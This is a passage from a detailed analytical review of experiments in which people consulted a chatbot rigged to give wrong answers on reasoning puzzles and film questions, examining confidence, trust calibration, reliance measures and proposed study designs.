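| With the chatbot | 77.0 | 51.3% | 25.7 |

Confidence rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by about 5.5, so the gain in accuracy matched roughly half of the gain in confidence. The remaining 6 points or so are extra overconfidence, but the margin of error is also roughly 6 points, so the true increase in overconfidence could be close to zero. Study 1 is good evidence that the chatbot made people more confident, but much weaker evidence that it made them more overconfident.

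Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy existed without AI. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, had 59 students at the University of Heidelberg solve the three original puzzles and then estimate how many they got right. On average, they guessed 2.41 but had solved 1.86, a gap of about 18 percentage points. In a second experiment with 90 students, the gap was about 22 points. The Wharton Brain-Only group's gap falls between these two. *Gender Differences in Performance Predictions*, which tested 131 students at Kiel University on a seven-item version, also found that both men and women overestimated their scores.

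The Heidelberg students were overconfident on the CRT, but they underestimated their scores on a general knowledge quiz that Mata also gave them. They were about as confident in their wrong CRT answers as in their right quiz answers. The CRT produces this overconfidence because its wrong answers come to mind so easily.

With the chatbot, the gap also depends on how often the researchers made it wrong. If it had been right about every puzzle and people had reported the same confidence, the gap would have been 6 points (77.0 minus 71.0), far smaller than the Brain-Only group's. If it had always been wrong, the gap would have been about 45 points. The two groups' gaps would have been equal if the chatbot had been right about two-thirds of the time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, where the advice was always wrong, access to AI nearly doubled people's confidence,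 while their accuracy was about a third of what it was without AI. A figure for how overconfident AI makes people therefore means little without the AI's error rate.

### Does 77 on the slider mean a 77% chance?

Subtracting accuracy from confidence treats the slider as a probability, but participants may not have used it that way. Someone who chose 77 might have expected to get 77% of the puzzles right, or between five and six out of seven. They might instead have meant 77 as a loose rating, equivalent to "fairly sure".

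An overall rating is especially ambiguous. A participant who is certain of five answers and has no idea about the other two could choose 70, as a rough average, or 20, because she is fairly sure that at least one answer is wrong.

Researchers can avoid this by asking people to estimate their score, as Mata did. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used both methods. In the study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. They rated their confidence in every answer on a slider labelled from "unsure" to "certain", with no mention of probability. They also estimated their total score, and overestimated it by four questions, or 20 percentage points.

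These score estimates give gaps close to those from the Wharton slider. The people and questions differed, so this is only weak evidence that the slider works roughly like a probability on average. But even if a rating of 77 doesn't mean a 77% chance, comparing the two Wharton groups still shows that the chatbot raised confidence, as long as both groups used the slider in the same way.

The confidence slider in the Wharton study could reflect participants' confidence in themselves or in the chatbot. A person who copies an answer from ChatGPT and rates it at 90 could mean "I am good at these puzzles" or "ChatGPT is good at these puzzles". *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured the two separately, before participants did each task. People who were more confident in themselves did better, whether or not they received AI advice, while confidence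 in the AI had no significant relationship with accuracy. The distinction matters for Shaw and Nave's suggestion that people come to see the AI's reasoning as their own, because only a rise in self-confidence would support it.

A gap between confidence and accuracy also doesn't show that people were unreasonable. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst asks when researchers can infer irrational overconfidence from such a gap, for example when only 60% of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence are true. Wharton participants who had found ChatGPT reliable in the past had some reason to feel sure of its answers, though less than they would have had on a medical question they couldn't check themselves.

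### Ratings after every puzzle

In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer before the feedback group learned whether it was right. Ratings averaged 82.2 on trials with the chatbot available and 77.5 on the Brain-Only trial, a difference of 4.7 points. This is less than half the rise in Study 1, but the studies aren't directly comparable because people in Study 3 lost the chatbot for a single puzzle, which may itself have lowered their confidence.

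In their abstract, Shaw and Nave attribute the rise in confidence to "engaging" the AI, but both studies compared trials or people that had access to the AI with those that did not. The confidence figure of 82.2 includes many trials on which people had access but didn't open the chat. If people opened it on about 60% of trials, as the standard errors in the paper imply, and if it had no effect when closed, then consulting it raised confidence by about 8 points.

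Confidence was about the same on AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials, although accuracy differed by almost 37 points. This null result is much more informative than the one in Study 1. Shaw and Nave appear to report their coefficients in standard deviations of about 25 points, since they give the 4.7-point difference as 0.19. On that scale, the estimated difference in confidence between trials with right and wrong advice is less than half a point, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 2 points.

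The table gives the overconfidence gaps for Study 3. Shaw and Nave don't report separate confidence averages for the two kinds of advice, so the last two rows both use 82.2.

| Study 3 | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Only trial | 77.5 | 52.7% | 24.8 |
| All trials with the chatbot | 82.2 | 56.1% | 26.1 |
| AI-Accurate trials | 82.2 | 74.4% | 7.8 |
| AI-Faulty trials | 82.2 | 37.7% | 44.5 |

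On average, people were about as overconfident with the chatbot as without it. But that average combines trials on which they were close to calibrated with trials on which they were far too confident, and they rated their confidence the same on both. Dolan was therefore right to report that access to the chatbot raised confidence even when its advice was wrong.

People may not have become less confident partly because the chatbot gave the wrong answer they were already likely to think of. Mata reviews evidence that people feel sure of wrong CRT answers because they haven't thought of an alternative. In one study, people became much less confident in their earlier wrong answers when they saw the correct one listed as an option. A Wharton participant who thought of 10 cents and then read "10 cents" in the chat saw no alternative. If the chatbot had said 7 cents, they might have become less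 confident.

Payment and feedback reduced overconfidence more than Shaw and Nave suggest. They write that confidence did not reliably increase in the group that received both, but their estimate is a fall of about 3 points (p = 0.066). Accuracy on trials with the chatbot was 63.3% in that group and 49.6% in the control group. Even if confidence was the same in both groups, it exceeded accuracy by about 19 points with payment and feedback and 33 points without. People who are repeatedly told they were wrong have good reason not to become more confident as they try harder.

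The main text gives no confidence results for Study 2, and that study can't show whether access to AI inflates confidence, because each person gave a single rating covering the Brain-Only puzzle and the other six. Yet Shaw and Nave say the ratings in Study 3 mirrored a pattern of AI access inflating confidence in Studies 1 and 2.

### Ten more points of confidence

Shaw and Nave also found that confidence ratings gave some indication of accuracy. On Study 3 trials with the chatbot, a 10-point increase in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. That is equivalent to going from a 50% chance of being correct to 55%.

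Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. If people were perfectly calibrated, going from 70 to 80 on the confidence slider would raise the odds of being right from 2.33 to 4, a 71% increase. The observed odds ratio of 1.22 per 10 points implies that even going from 0 to 100 would multiply the odds by only about 7. Having a correct chatbot rather than a faulty one multiplied the odds by 9.7, but people's confidence did not reflect that difference.

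Confidence predicted accuracy even though it was the same for right and wrong advice. This is possible because the 22% figure comes from a model that compares answers given after the same kind of advice. Of two people who both had a faulty chatbot, for example, one might have solved the puzzle and felt sure, while the other copied the chatbot with some doubt. Mata found that people who solve CRT puzzles are especially confident, presumably because they know they have avoided a trap.

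The table below shows how this could work. The answer counts are close to those in Study 3, but the confidence ratings are invented.

| Out of 100 trials of each kind | AI-Accurate | AI-Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74, average confidence 85 | 38, average confidence 88 |
| Wrong answers | 26, average confidence 75 | 62, average confidence 78 |
| All answers | Average confidence 82 | Average confidence 82 |

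In both columns, participants were 10 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, yet the two columns have the same overall average. A participant could use these ratings to decide which answers to check first, but not to tell that the chatbot had started giving bad advice.

The distinction also matters for Nave's phrase "confidently wrong", which describes wrong answers rather than wrong advice. The main text doesn't give the average confidence for wrong answers, but it must have been high on AI-Faulty trials. Even if everyone who answered correctly on those trials had set the confidence slider to 100, confidence in the wrong answers would still have averaged about 71.

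It's less clear that the chatbot made people more confident in their wrong answers than they would have been alone. The same calculation for the Brain-Only trial gives a minimum of only 52, but the true figure could be much higher. Mata cites studies without AI in which people who got such problems wrong were 85% or 91.5% confident. Shaw and Nave could settle this by comparing confidence in wrong answers with and without the chatbot.

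### Did people who trusted AI become more confident?

Access to the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 points, the difference between everyone with access and everyone without it, whatever their level of trust in AI. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's main text doesn't analyze confidence by trust, so it doesn't show that people with high trust grew more confident. Dolan also reports the two findings separately.

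The merged claim could still be true. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, so if consulting it raises confidence, theirs would have risen more. But people who distrust AI might also gain confidence, because someone who finds a mistake in the chatbot's answer and works out the right one has good reason to feel sure.

Shaw and Nave could use the Study 1 data to test whether the difference in confidence between people with and without the chatbot was larger among those with higher trust scores. The result would be hard to interpret because participants answered the trust questions last, and those who thought they had done well on the puzzles might have given the AI some of the credit.

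Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire on people's understanding and use of AI. They similarly found that participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. That doesn't support the merged claim, because knowing about AI is not the same as trusting it. People who know more about AI may even trust it less. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel, which found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

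## What the design can show about trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. Shaw and Nave treat it as the main practical issue because people need to know when to trust an AI. Their experiments show how right and wrong advice affected people's accuracy. They can't show whether people's trust matched the chatbot's reliability, because the chatbot was right about half the time for everyone.

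### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Calibration is how closely that trust matches what the system can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities. One of Lee and See's examples is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when some paper mill operators rejected useful automated controllers.

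Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who expects 80% accuracy from a chatbot that is right half the time, and 85% from one that is right 95% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust varies with the particular function or moment. A person might trust ChatGPT to translate a menu but not to do a sum, or trust it less after a bad update.

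High trust is appropriate when a system is very reliable, so it isn't the same as overtrust. People with high trust also don't always miss more errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who were more complacent about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest, only as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a system can do.

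In the Wharton experiments, people with higher trust scores followed more wrong answers, but the scores can't show whether they overtrusted the chatbot. The AI-Users' average of 4.44 in Study 2 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. To measure calibration, researchers have to put trust and reliability on the same scale, for example by asking participants how many of the chatbot's next ten answers will be right.

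### Knowing the error rate and catching the errors

A person can be right about a chatbot's overall reliability and still follow its wrong answers. Suppose Ana knows that the Wharton chatbot is right half the time, and flips a coin to decide whether to follow each answer. Her belief is calibrated, but she accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Ben wrongly thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time, but he catches all its errors because he likes arithmetic and checks every answer.

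*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Ben meets this definition and Ana doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition mixes up beliefs about overall accuracy with judgements of single cases. The definition can also produce contradictions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following it more. But a case-by-case count of their mistakes often shows that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much.

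Guo and colleagues instead imagine a person who has an answer of their own, sees the AI's answer, and chooses between the two. The person's reliance is the chance that they choose the AI's answer when the answers differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

Cases where the person and the AI agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideal chooser, who knows how often the person and the AI are right and makes the best use of everything on the screen. People fall short of this ideal in two ways. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions, they found that people had followed the AI too often, but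 this did very little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The same analysis of the Wharton data would need people's own answers, which Shaw and Nave didn't record, but the earlier estimates for Study 1 can stand in for them. Suppose people consulted the chatbot on 200 puzzles, got right advice on 100 and wrong advice on 100, and would have solved 46% of the 200 alone.

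| Own answer and chatbot's answer | Puzzles | Sided with the chatbot | Ideal chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right, person wrong | 54 | 46 | 54 |
| Chatbot wrong, person right | 46 | 27 | 0 |

The ideal chooser gets 146 of the 200 right, or 73%, while participants got about 111, or 56%. Participants sided with the chatbot in 73 of these 100 conflicts, when the ideal was 54. An ideal chooser who had to side with it 73 times would have scored 127. By this rough estimate, participants lost 19 correct answers by relying on the chatbot too often and another 16 by relying on it on the wrong occasions. Sampling error alone could put the 19 between 10 and 28. The table also leaves out puzzles on which the person and the chatbot gave different wrong answers, which should be few.

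Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two simpler measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong answers that they correct after correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of their right answers that they keep after wrong advice. The table implies about 85% and 41% for the Wharton participants. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was right on half the reviews. When the AI gave no explanations, they scored 30% and 72%, so they mostly stuck to their own answers. But unlike the Wharton participants, they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they hadn't chosen to ask for it.

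Schemmer and colleagues then define reliance as appropriate if people with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. This standard gives some odd results when applied to the Wharton groups.

| Accuracy | People alone | Chatbot alone | People with access to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 50% | 51.3% |
| Study 2, no limit | 46.9% | about 50% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 32.6% | about 50% | 38.9% |
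| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | about 50% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | about 50% | 63.3% |

Study 1 and the Study 2 group without a time limit pass by a margin well within sampling error. The group with pay and feedback was the best at telling right advice from wrong, but it narrowly fails because its members were so good at the puzzles by themselves. The group with the 30-second limit fails by 11 points. Its members would have done better by copying every answer, if they had managed to do so in time, so by this standard they relied on the chatbot too little.

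### What participants could know

The ideal chooser knows that the chatbot is wrong half the time, but the participants didn't. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that the researchers simply said ChatGPT was available and people could use it however they wanted.

Participants also had little chance to find out how reliable the chatbot was, since only the pay-and-feedback group in Study 3 learned which answers were right. Testing the chatbot with a question of their own would have reassured them, because it worked like ordinary ChatGPT on anything except the current puzzle.

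The researchers randomised which puzzles the chatbot got wrong, so participants couldn't learn that it was good at one kind of puzzle and bad at another. Trust with high specificity, which here would mean trusting the chatbot on some kinds of puzzle but not others, would not have helped them. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if people can't detect an AI's errors at all, the best policy is to follow it always if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse.

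But people could detect these errors one at a time, with what Shaw called "that little bit of verification". In Studies 1 and 2, checking was also the only way to learn how reliable the chatbot was. Someone who never checked would not notice any errors, so they had no reason to trust it less on the seventh puzzle than on the first.

### Was it reasonable to follow the chatbot?

Researchers can judge reliance by its outcome (whether the advice was right) or by its strategy (whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person), a distinction Guo and colleagues credit to Fok and Weld. Following a wrong answer is always a mistake in outcome, but whether it is a mistake in strategy depends on what the person had reason to expect.

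Suppose a participant expects ChatGPT to be right about 90% of the time, based on her experience with it. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which treats her as if she had already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so Beta(9, 1) gives 90%. If someone then marks six of the chatbot's answers in front of her, and three are right and three are wrong, her belief becomes Beta(9 + 3, 1 + 3), or Beta(12, 4). She should now expect the chatbot to be right 12/16, or 75%, of the time.

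That is well above the 46% that people scored unaided. So even after seeing the chatbot fail on half the puzzles, she could sensibly expect to do better by following it than by trusting her own first answer. With ten times as much experience (a Beta(90, 10) prior), she should still expect it to be right 88% of the time.

People in a psychology experiment might suspect that the researchers have rigged the chatbot. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 95% chance that it is a normal chatbot, which gets 90% of puzzles right, and a 5% chance that it is rigged to get only half right. After seeing three right and three wrong answers, she should think there is about a 53% chance that it is rigged, but she should still expect it to get about 69% of puzzles right.

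Shaw and Nave expected feedback in Study 3 to weaken deference that rests on the AI's perceived accuracy, but each participant had only six puzzles with the chatbot, which should be too few to weaken it much. Participants with pay and feedback solved 64% of puzzles on their own, so they would have done better to ignore a chatbot that was right half the time. But a participant who started at Beta(9, 1) would need to see about 20 answers, half of them wrong, before her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy fell below 64%. Participants with pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they asked for. Shaw and Nave concluded that surrender persists, but sensible deference would also have persisted.

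Participants can be faulted because checking the chatbot's answers works better than either following them or guessing. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, a person who rejects every wrong answer and then solves those puzzles at the usual 46% rate will score about 86%. Participants could check answers without knowing the chatbot's error rate. The arithmetic was easy, and many of those who received pay and feedback evidently did it.

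Checking an answer took little effort, but a mistake also cost little money. At Study 3's rate of 20 cents per right answer, and ignoring the lottery, a person who could solve 64% of the puzzles and thought the chatbot was 90% reliable would expect to gain about 1 cent from checking an answer. If she knew it was right only half the time, she would expect to gain about 6 cents. The other groups earned nothing extra for being right. A participant who trusted ChatGPT therefore had a fair reason to follow it and little reason to check. Her answers can't show whether she had weighed this up or just stopped thinking.

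### The same behaviour with a better or worse chatbot

Whether people rely on a chatbot too much depends on how often it is right. The table applies the earlier break-even formula for Study 1, 31.5 + 39.5*p*, to chatbots that solve different shares *p* of the puzzles correctly. It compares the results with working alone and with asking the chatbot about every puzzle and copying its answers.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Alone | Study 1 behaviour | Always ask and copy |
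|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.8% | 41.4% | 25% |
| 36% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 45.8% | 61.1% | 75% |
| 90% | 45.8% | 67.1% | 90% |

Access to the chatbot helps when its accuracy is above the break-even point of about 36%. Above about 52%, people would do even better by copying every answer. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people behaving in the way the press described as surrender would score 23 points lower than if they copied every answer, mainly because they left the chat closed on nearly half the puzzles.

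The break-even point also depends on how well people do without AI. In Study 3 it was about 31% for the control group and 53% for the group with pay and feedback, with margins of around 20 points either way for both figures.

All of this assumes that people would behave the same way however accurate the chatbot was or, in Lee and See's terms, that their trust has no resolution. If people noticed that a chatbot was bad and used it less, they would lose less than the table suggests, and if they used a good one more, they would gain more. A study of calibration has to find out whether people would adjust like this. Shaw and Nave's data can't show it, because they never varied the chatbot's overall accuracy.

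In one figure title, Shaw and Nave credit incentives and feedback with improving "System 3 calibration in AI-Users". The figure shows accuracy with right and wrong advice, which is evidence about catching particular errors, as Ben does, and not about knowing the error rate, as Ana does. Averaged over right and wrong advice, pay and feedback lowered the follow rate from about 84% to 75%. This is closer to the chatbot's 50% accuracy, but the two don't need to match. Ana's follow rate equals the chatbot's accuracy, yet she would do no better than chance at picking which answers to follow.

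### A design that would test calibration

Researchers could test calibration by giving different groups chatbots with different accuracy, say 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They could tell some participants the figure and let others learn it from experience. They could ask participants, before the puzzles and again after every few answers, how many of the chatbot's next ten answers they expect to be right. People's trust would be calibrated if those estimates rose in step with the true accuracy, rather than staying much the same for every chatbot.

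The most informative group would be people who knew the chatbot was right only 30% of the time. Their past experience with ChatGPT couldn't justify copying this chatbot, because they would know they could do better alone. If they still followed 80% of its wrong answers, that would be much stronger evidence of surrender than anything in the three Wharton experiments.

Pay and feedback would need separate groups. Crossing four levels of accuracy with disclosure, pay and feedback makes 32 groups, or 3,200 people at 100 per group, so two smaller experiments might be better. An accurate chatbot makes few errors to study. If it is right 90% of the time and people consult it as often as they did in Study 1, 100 people with seven puzzles each would see fewer than 40 wrong answers in total. One solution is to let people get used to chatbots of different accuracy, then give everyone the same mix of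 right and wrong advice on a final set of puzzles.

Jones and colleagues ran a simple version of this with students. For each student, the AI was either always right or always wrong until it gave a final wrong answer. Real chatbots are rarely at either extreme, so the accuracy levels in between matter more.

The researchers should also record people's own answers before showing them the advice, at least in some groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this kind of step-by-step procedure. Comparing these groups with groups that see the advice straight away would show how much answering first changes people's behaviour.

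### Explanations, and answering first

Shaw and Nave suggest that AI tools could encourage people to think by showing confidence scores, signs of uncertainty or transparent explanations, but the evidence on explanations is discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases that people handled correctly by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and explanations didn't measurably help them tell right advice from wrong. Among the studies of interventions that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, seven reported improvements, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

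The Wharton chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people still followed most of them. Confidence scores would help only if they were lower for wrong answers, and this chatbot presented both right and wrong answers confidently. Telling people how accurate an AI is may work better. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a different experiment, on fake hotel reviews, and found that people who were told the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who were shown a heatmap as an explanation.

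Shaw and Nave also advise people to form their own answer before they ask an AI. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a third experiment gives this advice some support. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than those who saw the AI's prediction along with the case. However, they were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow the AI.

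The advice would help some people more than others on the Wharton puzzles. A person who has already worked out 5 cents will notice that the chatbot's "10 cents" is different and have a reason to check. But a person who has written down 10 cents will get the same wrong answer from the chatbot.

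## Whether the result holds for other tasks and AI models

Shaw and Nave concede that they used one kind of puzzle, in a controlled setting, and saw each person only once. They suggest trying probability problems, everyday decisions and moral judgements next, and extending the work to financial apps, online health platforms and retail sites. They also want to follow people for longer, since trust in an AI may grow or fade with experience. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

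Shaw and Nave are less cautious when they discuss theory, where they call surrender a "native dynamic" of thinking with AI, not a by-product of any single context. Their evidence is that the quality of the advice mattered greatly under every condition. The odds of a right answer were 15.5 times higher with an accurate chatbot than with a faulty one in ordinary conditions, 14.3 times higher under a 30-second time limit and 11.1 times higher with pay and feedback. But everyone in those conditions faced the same kind of puzzle with the same chatbot, so the result might not hold for other subjects.

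### Replications and the nearest relatives

As of early December 2026, no other team seems to have published a direct replication with the same puzzles and procedure. Shaw and Nave did repeat their own result in Studies 2 and 3, where comparable groups followed wrong advice about as often as people in Study 1. A chance result is therefore unlikely, but a flaw in the puzzles, the hidden prompt or the scoring would have affected all three studies.

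Among outside teams, Jones and colleagues ran a test fairly similar to the Wharton study. Half of their 30 questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. Each had two options, and students in a trial run chose the right one 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI persuaded many people to accept wrong answers on these questions too, so accepting wrong advice isn't limited to the CRT. However, their AI argued for an assigned answer, so the experiments tested persuasion more than whether people hand a problem over to AI.

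Their fourth experiment also included human advisers, which the Wharton studies did not. The AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers, and a good track record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. This counts against the prediction by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues that a confident person would have the same effect as a chatbot. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the human advisers were ordinary participants and the AI may have argued better.

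### Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. The main outcome was whether people declined to answer, which the Wharton experiments didn't measure.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that online text seldom covers, because language models tend to make up answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Only some participants had access to it, but everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In the paid groups of the last three experiments, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents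 and declining to answer cost nothing.

| Film experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
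| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three comparisons are in the paper, but they come from different groups. The "I don't know" figures are from experiment 1b alone, which had the largest fall of the five experiments. The accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups of experiments 2 to 4 (27.5% and 9.2%). The confidence figures are from the unpaid groups of experiment 2, the only experiment that measured confidence.

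One sentence of the abstract says that people with AI were right about a third as often and that their confidence "nearly doubled". The accuracy figure comes from the unpaid groups, but confidence in those groups was about two and a half times as high with AI (76 versus 30). "Nearly doubled" matches the paid groups, where confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Paid people in experiment 2 were about half as accurate with AI and twice as confident.

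This is a much larger rise in confidence than the 11.7 points in Wharton's Study 1, and the tasks probably explain most of the difference. People are overconfident on CRT puzzles even without AI. On film questions, people working alone judged their accuracy well, with average confidence of 29.6 and accuracy of 27.6% in the unpaid group of experiment 2. With AI, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 66 points. Access to AI raised confidence in both tasks, but the size of the rise in one is a poor predictor of the rise in the other.

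The harm per consultation was more similar between the two studies. Unpaid people in experiment 2 consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. If the AI had no effect on the questions they didn't ask about, they lost roughly seven in ten of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The same calculation for Wharton's Study 1, with the same assumption, gives about six in ten. Neither figure appears in the papers.

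Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Answering made sense given their belief in the AI, although that belief was badly mistaken. With 10 cents to win or lose, a person should answer if they think they are more likely right than wrong. The paid group with AI was 73.5% confident on average, so they would expect to earn nearly 5 cents a question by answering.

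Participants in the film experiments also could not have caught the errors by thinking harder. A person can check the answer "10 cents" against the bat-and-ball puzzle, but can't work out from a question about a pirate ship's figurehead that an answer names the wrong animal. The film experiments are therefore good evidence that people accept confident wrong answers outside the CRT, but weaker evidence that they surrender in the sense of skipping an easy check.

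### Paying people, and showing advice unasked

Paying participants helped somewhat. Among those with AI, paid participants were right 6 or 7 percentage points more often than unpaid ones. They also asked the AI for advice on fewer questions, an average of 4.9 instead of 5.4 in experiment 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Payment made them more willing to decline to answer only in experiments 3 and 4, which reminded them of the stakes at every question. Even then, they declined far less often than people without AI.

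In Wharton's Study 3, where payment came with feedback, people also became much better at solving the puzzles without AI. In film experiments 3 and 4, payment didn't help people without AI, presumably because trying harder can't help someone recall a detail they never noticed. So the improvement among people with AI must have come from relying on it less. This means payment can reduce reliance without feedback, at least when people also lose money for errors.

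In experiment 4, participants no longer chose whether to consult the AI. Its answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in search engines. The results were close to those of experiment 3, with slightly lower accuracy. Unpaid participants scored 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range they would have scored by copying every AI answer. Copying would have scored above zero because the researchers' own key accepted at least one of the 18 recorded AI answers.

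Dolan reports that Shaw advises researchers to use real, optional chatbots. Only experiment 1a came close to this, because the others used recorded answers, and even in 1a people could submit the question but not hold a conversation. But experiments 1a and 1b gave similar results, which suggests that a live connection mattered little here.

Shaw's advice is still sound for some purposes, because only an optional chatbot can show how often people seek help. Participants in the film study asked about nearly every question anyway, so displaying the AI's answers automatically barely changed how many they saw. Wharton participants opened the chat on only about half their trials, so displaying answers automatically might have made a much bigger difference. Conversation can also matter, as Jones and colleagues found live discussion with an AI considerably more persuasive than a one-line hint naming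 an answer.

### Do warnings help?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used an easy task and an AI that was usually right. Participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue into healthy and diseased according to which of two colours had more cells. An AI suggestion appeared above each picture and was wrong on 10 of the 60, all of which had the same 60–40 split of colours. The disease and the AI were both fictitious.

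| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 15–19% |
| | No warning | 24–35% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
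| | No warning | 35% |
| | Warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% |

The ranges in experiment 2 cover two versions of the task, one in which the AI reported disease where there was none and one in which it missed real cases. On average across both versions, the warning cut errors from about 30% to 17%.

The wording "20% wrong" did best in experiment 1, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. It did better than no message only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, and the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The evidence for the general warning is also weak. Experiment 3, a preregistered repeat of experiment 2, found a 3-point difference while the AI was on, which could easily be due to chance.

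Vicente and Matute also claim that the warning helped after the AI was switched off, when people sorted more pictures alone. On the type of picture the AI used to get wrong, warned people in experiment 3 made errors 15% of the time, unwarned people 24% and people who never had the AI 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But showing a benefit requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

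People followed wrong suggestions much less often on this picture task than on the Wharton puzzles. They could check a picture at a glance, and the wrong answers weren't tempting in themselves, since people without the AI made errors on only 4% of these pictures. That low error rate also makes the result easier to interpret, because nearly all of the 35% error rate in the unwarned group must come from the AI's wrong suggestions.

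In experiment 3, more than 80% of participants with AI reported noticing errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. They still accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions. Telling people the error rate adds little if they can already estimate it and still don't catch the errors.

Trust was also linked to following wrong advice in this task. In all three experiments, people who made more errors on the wrong-advice pictures reported more trust in medical AI, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. Like Shaw and Nave, Vicente and Matute asked about trust afterwards, so these correlations can't show whether the trust or the errors came first.

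### Asking people to examine the AI's plan

Much of the work people do with AI has no single right answer to check against. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, in which an AI produced a plan and an accompanying draft. The 214 participants judged whether the draft was ready, and some first had to answer short questions about the plan. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions because they make a person think before going on.

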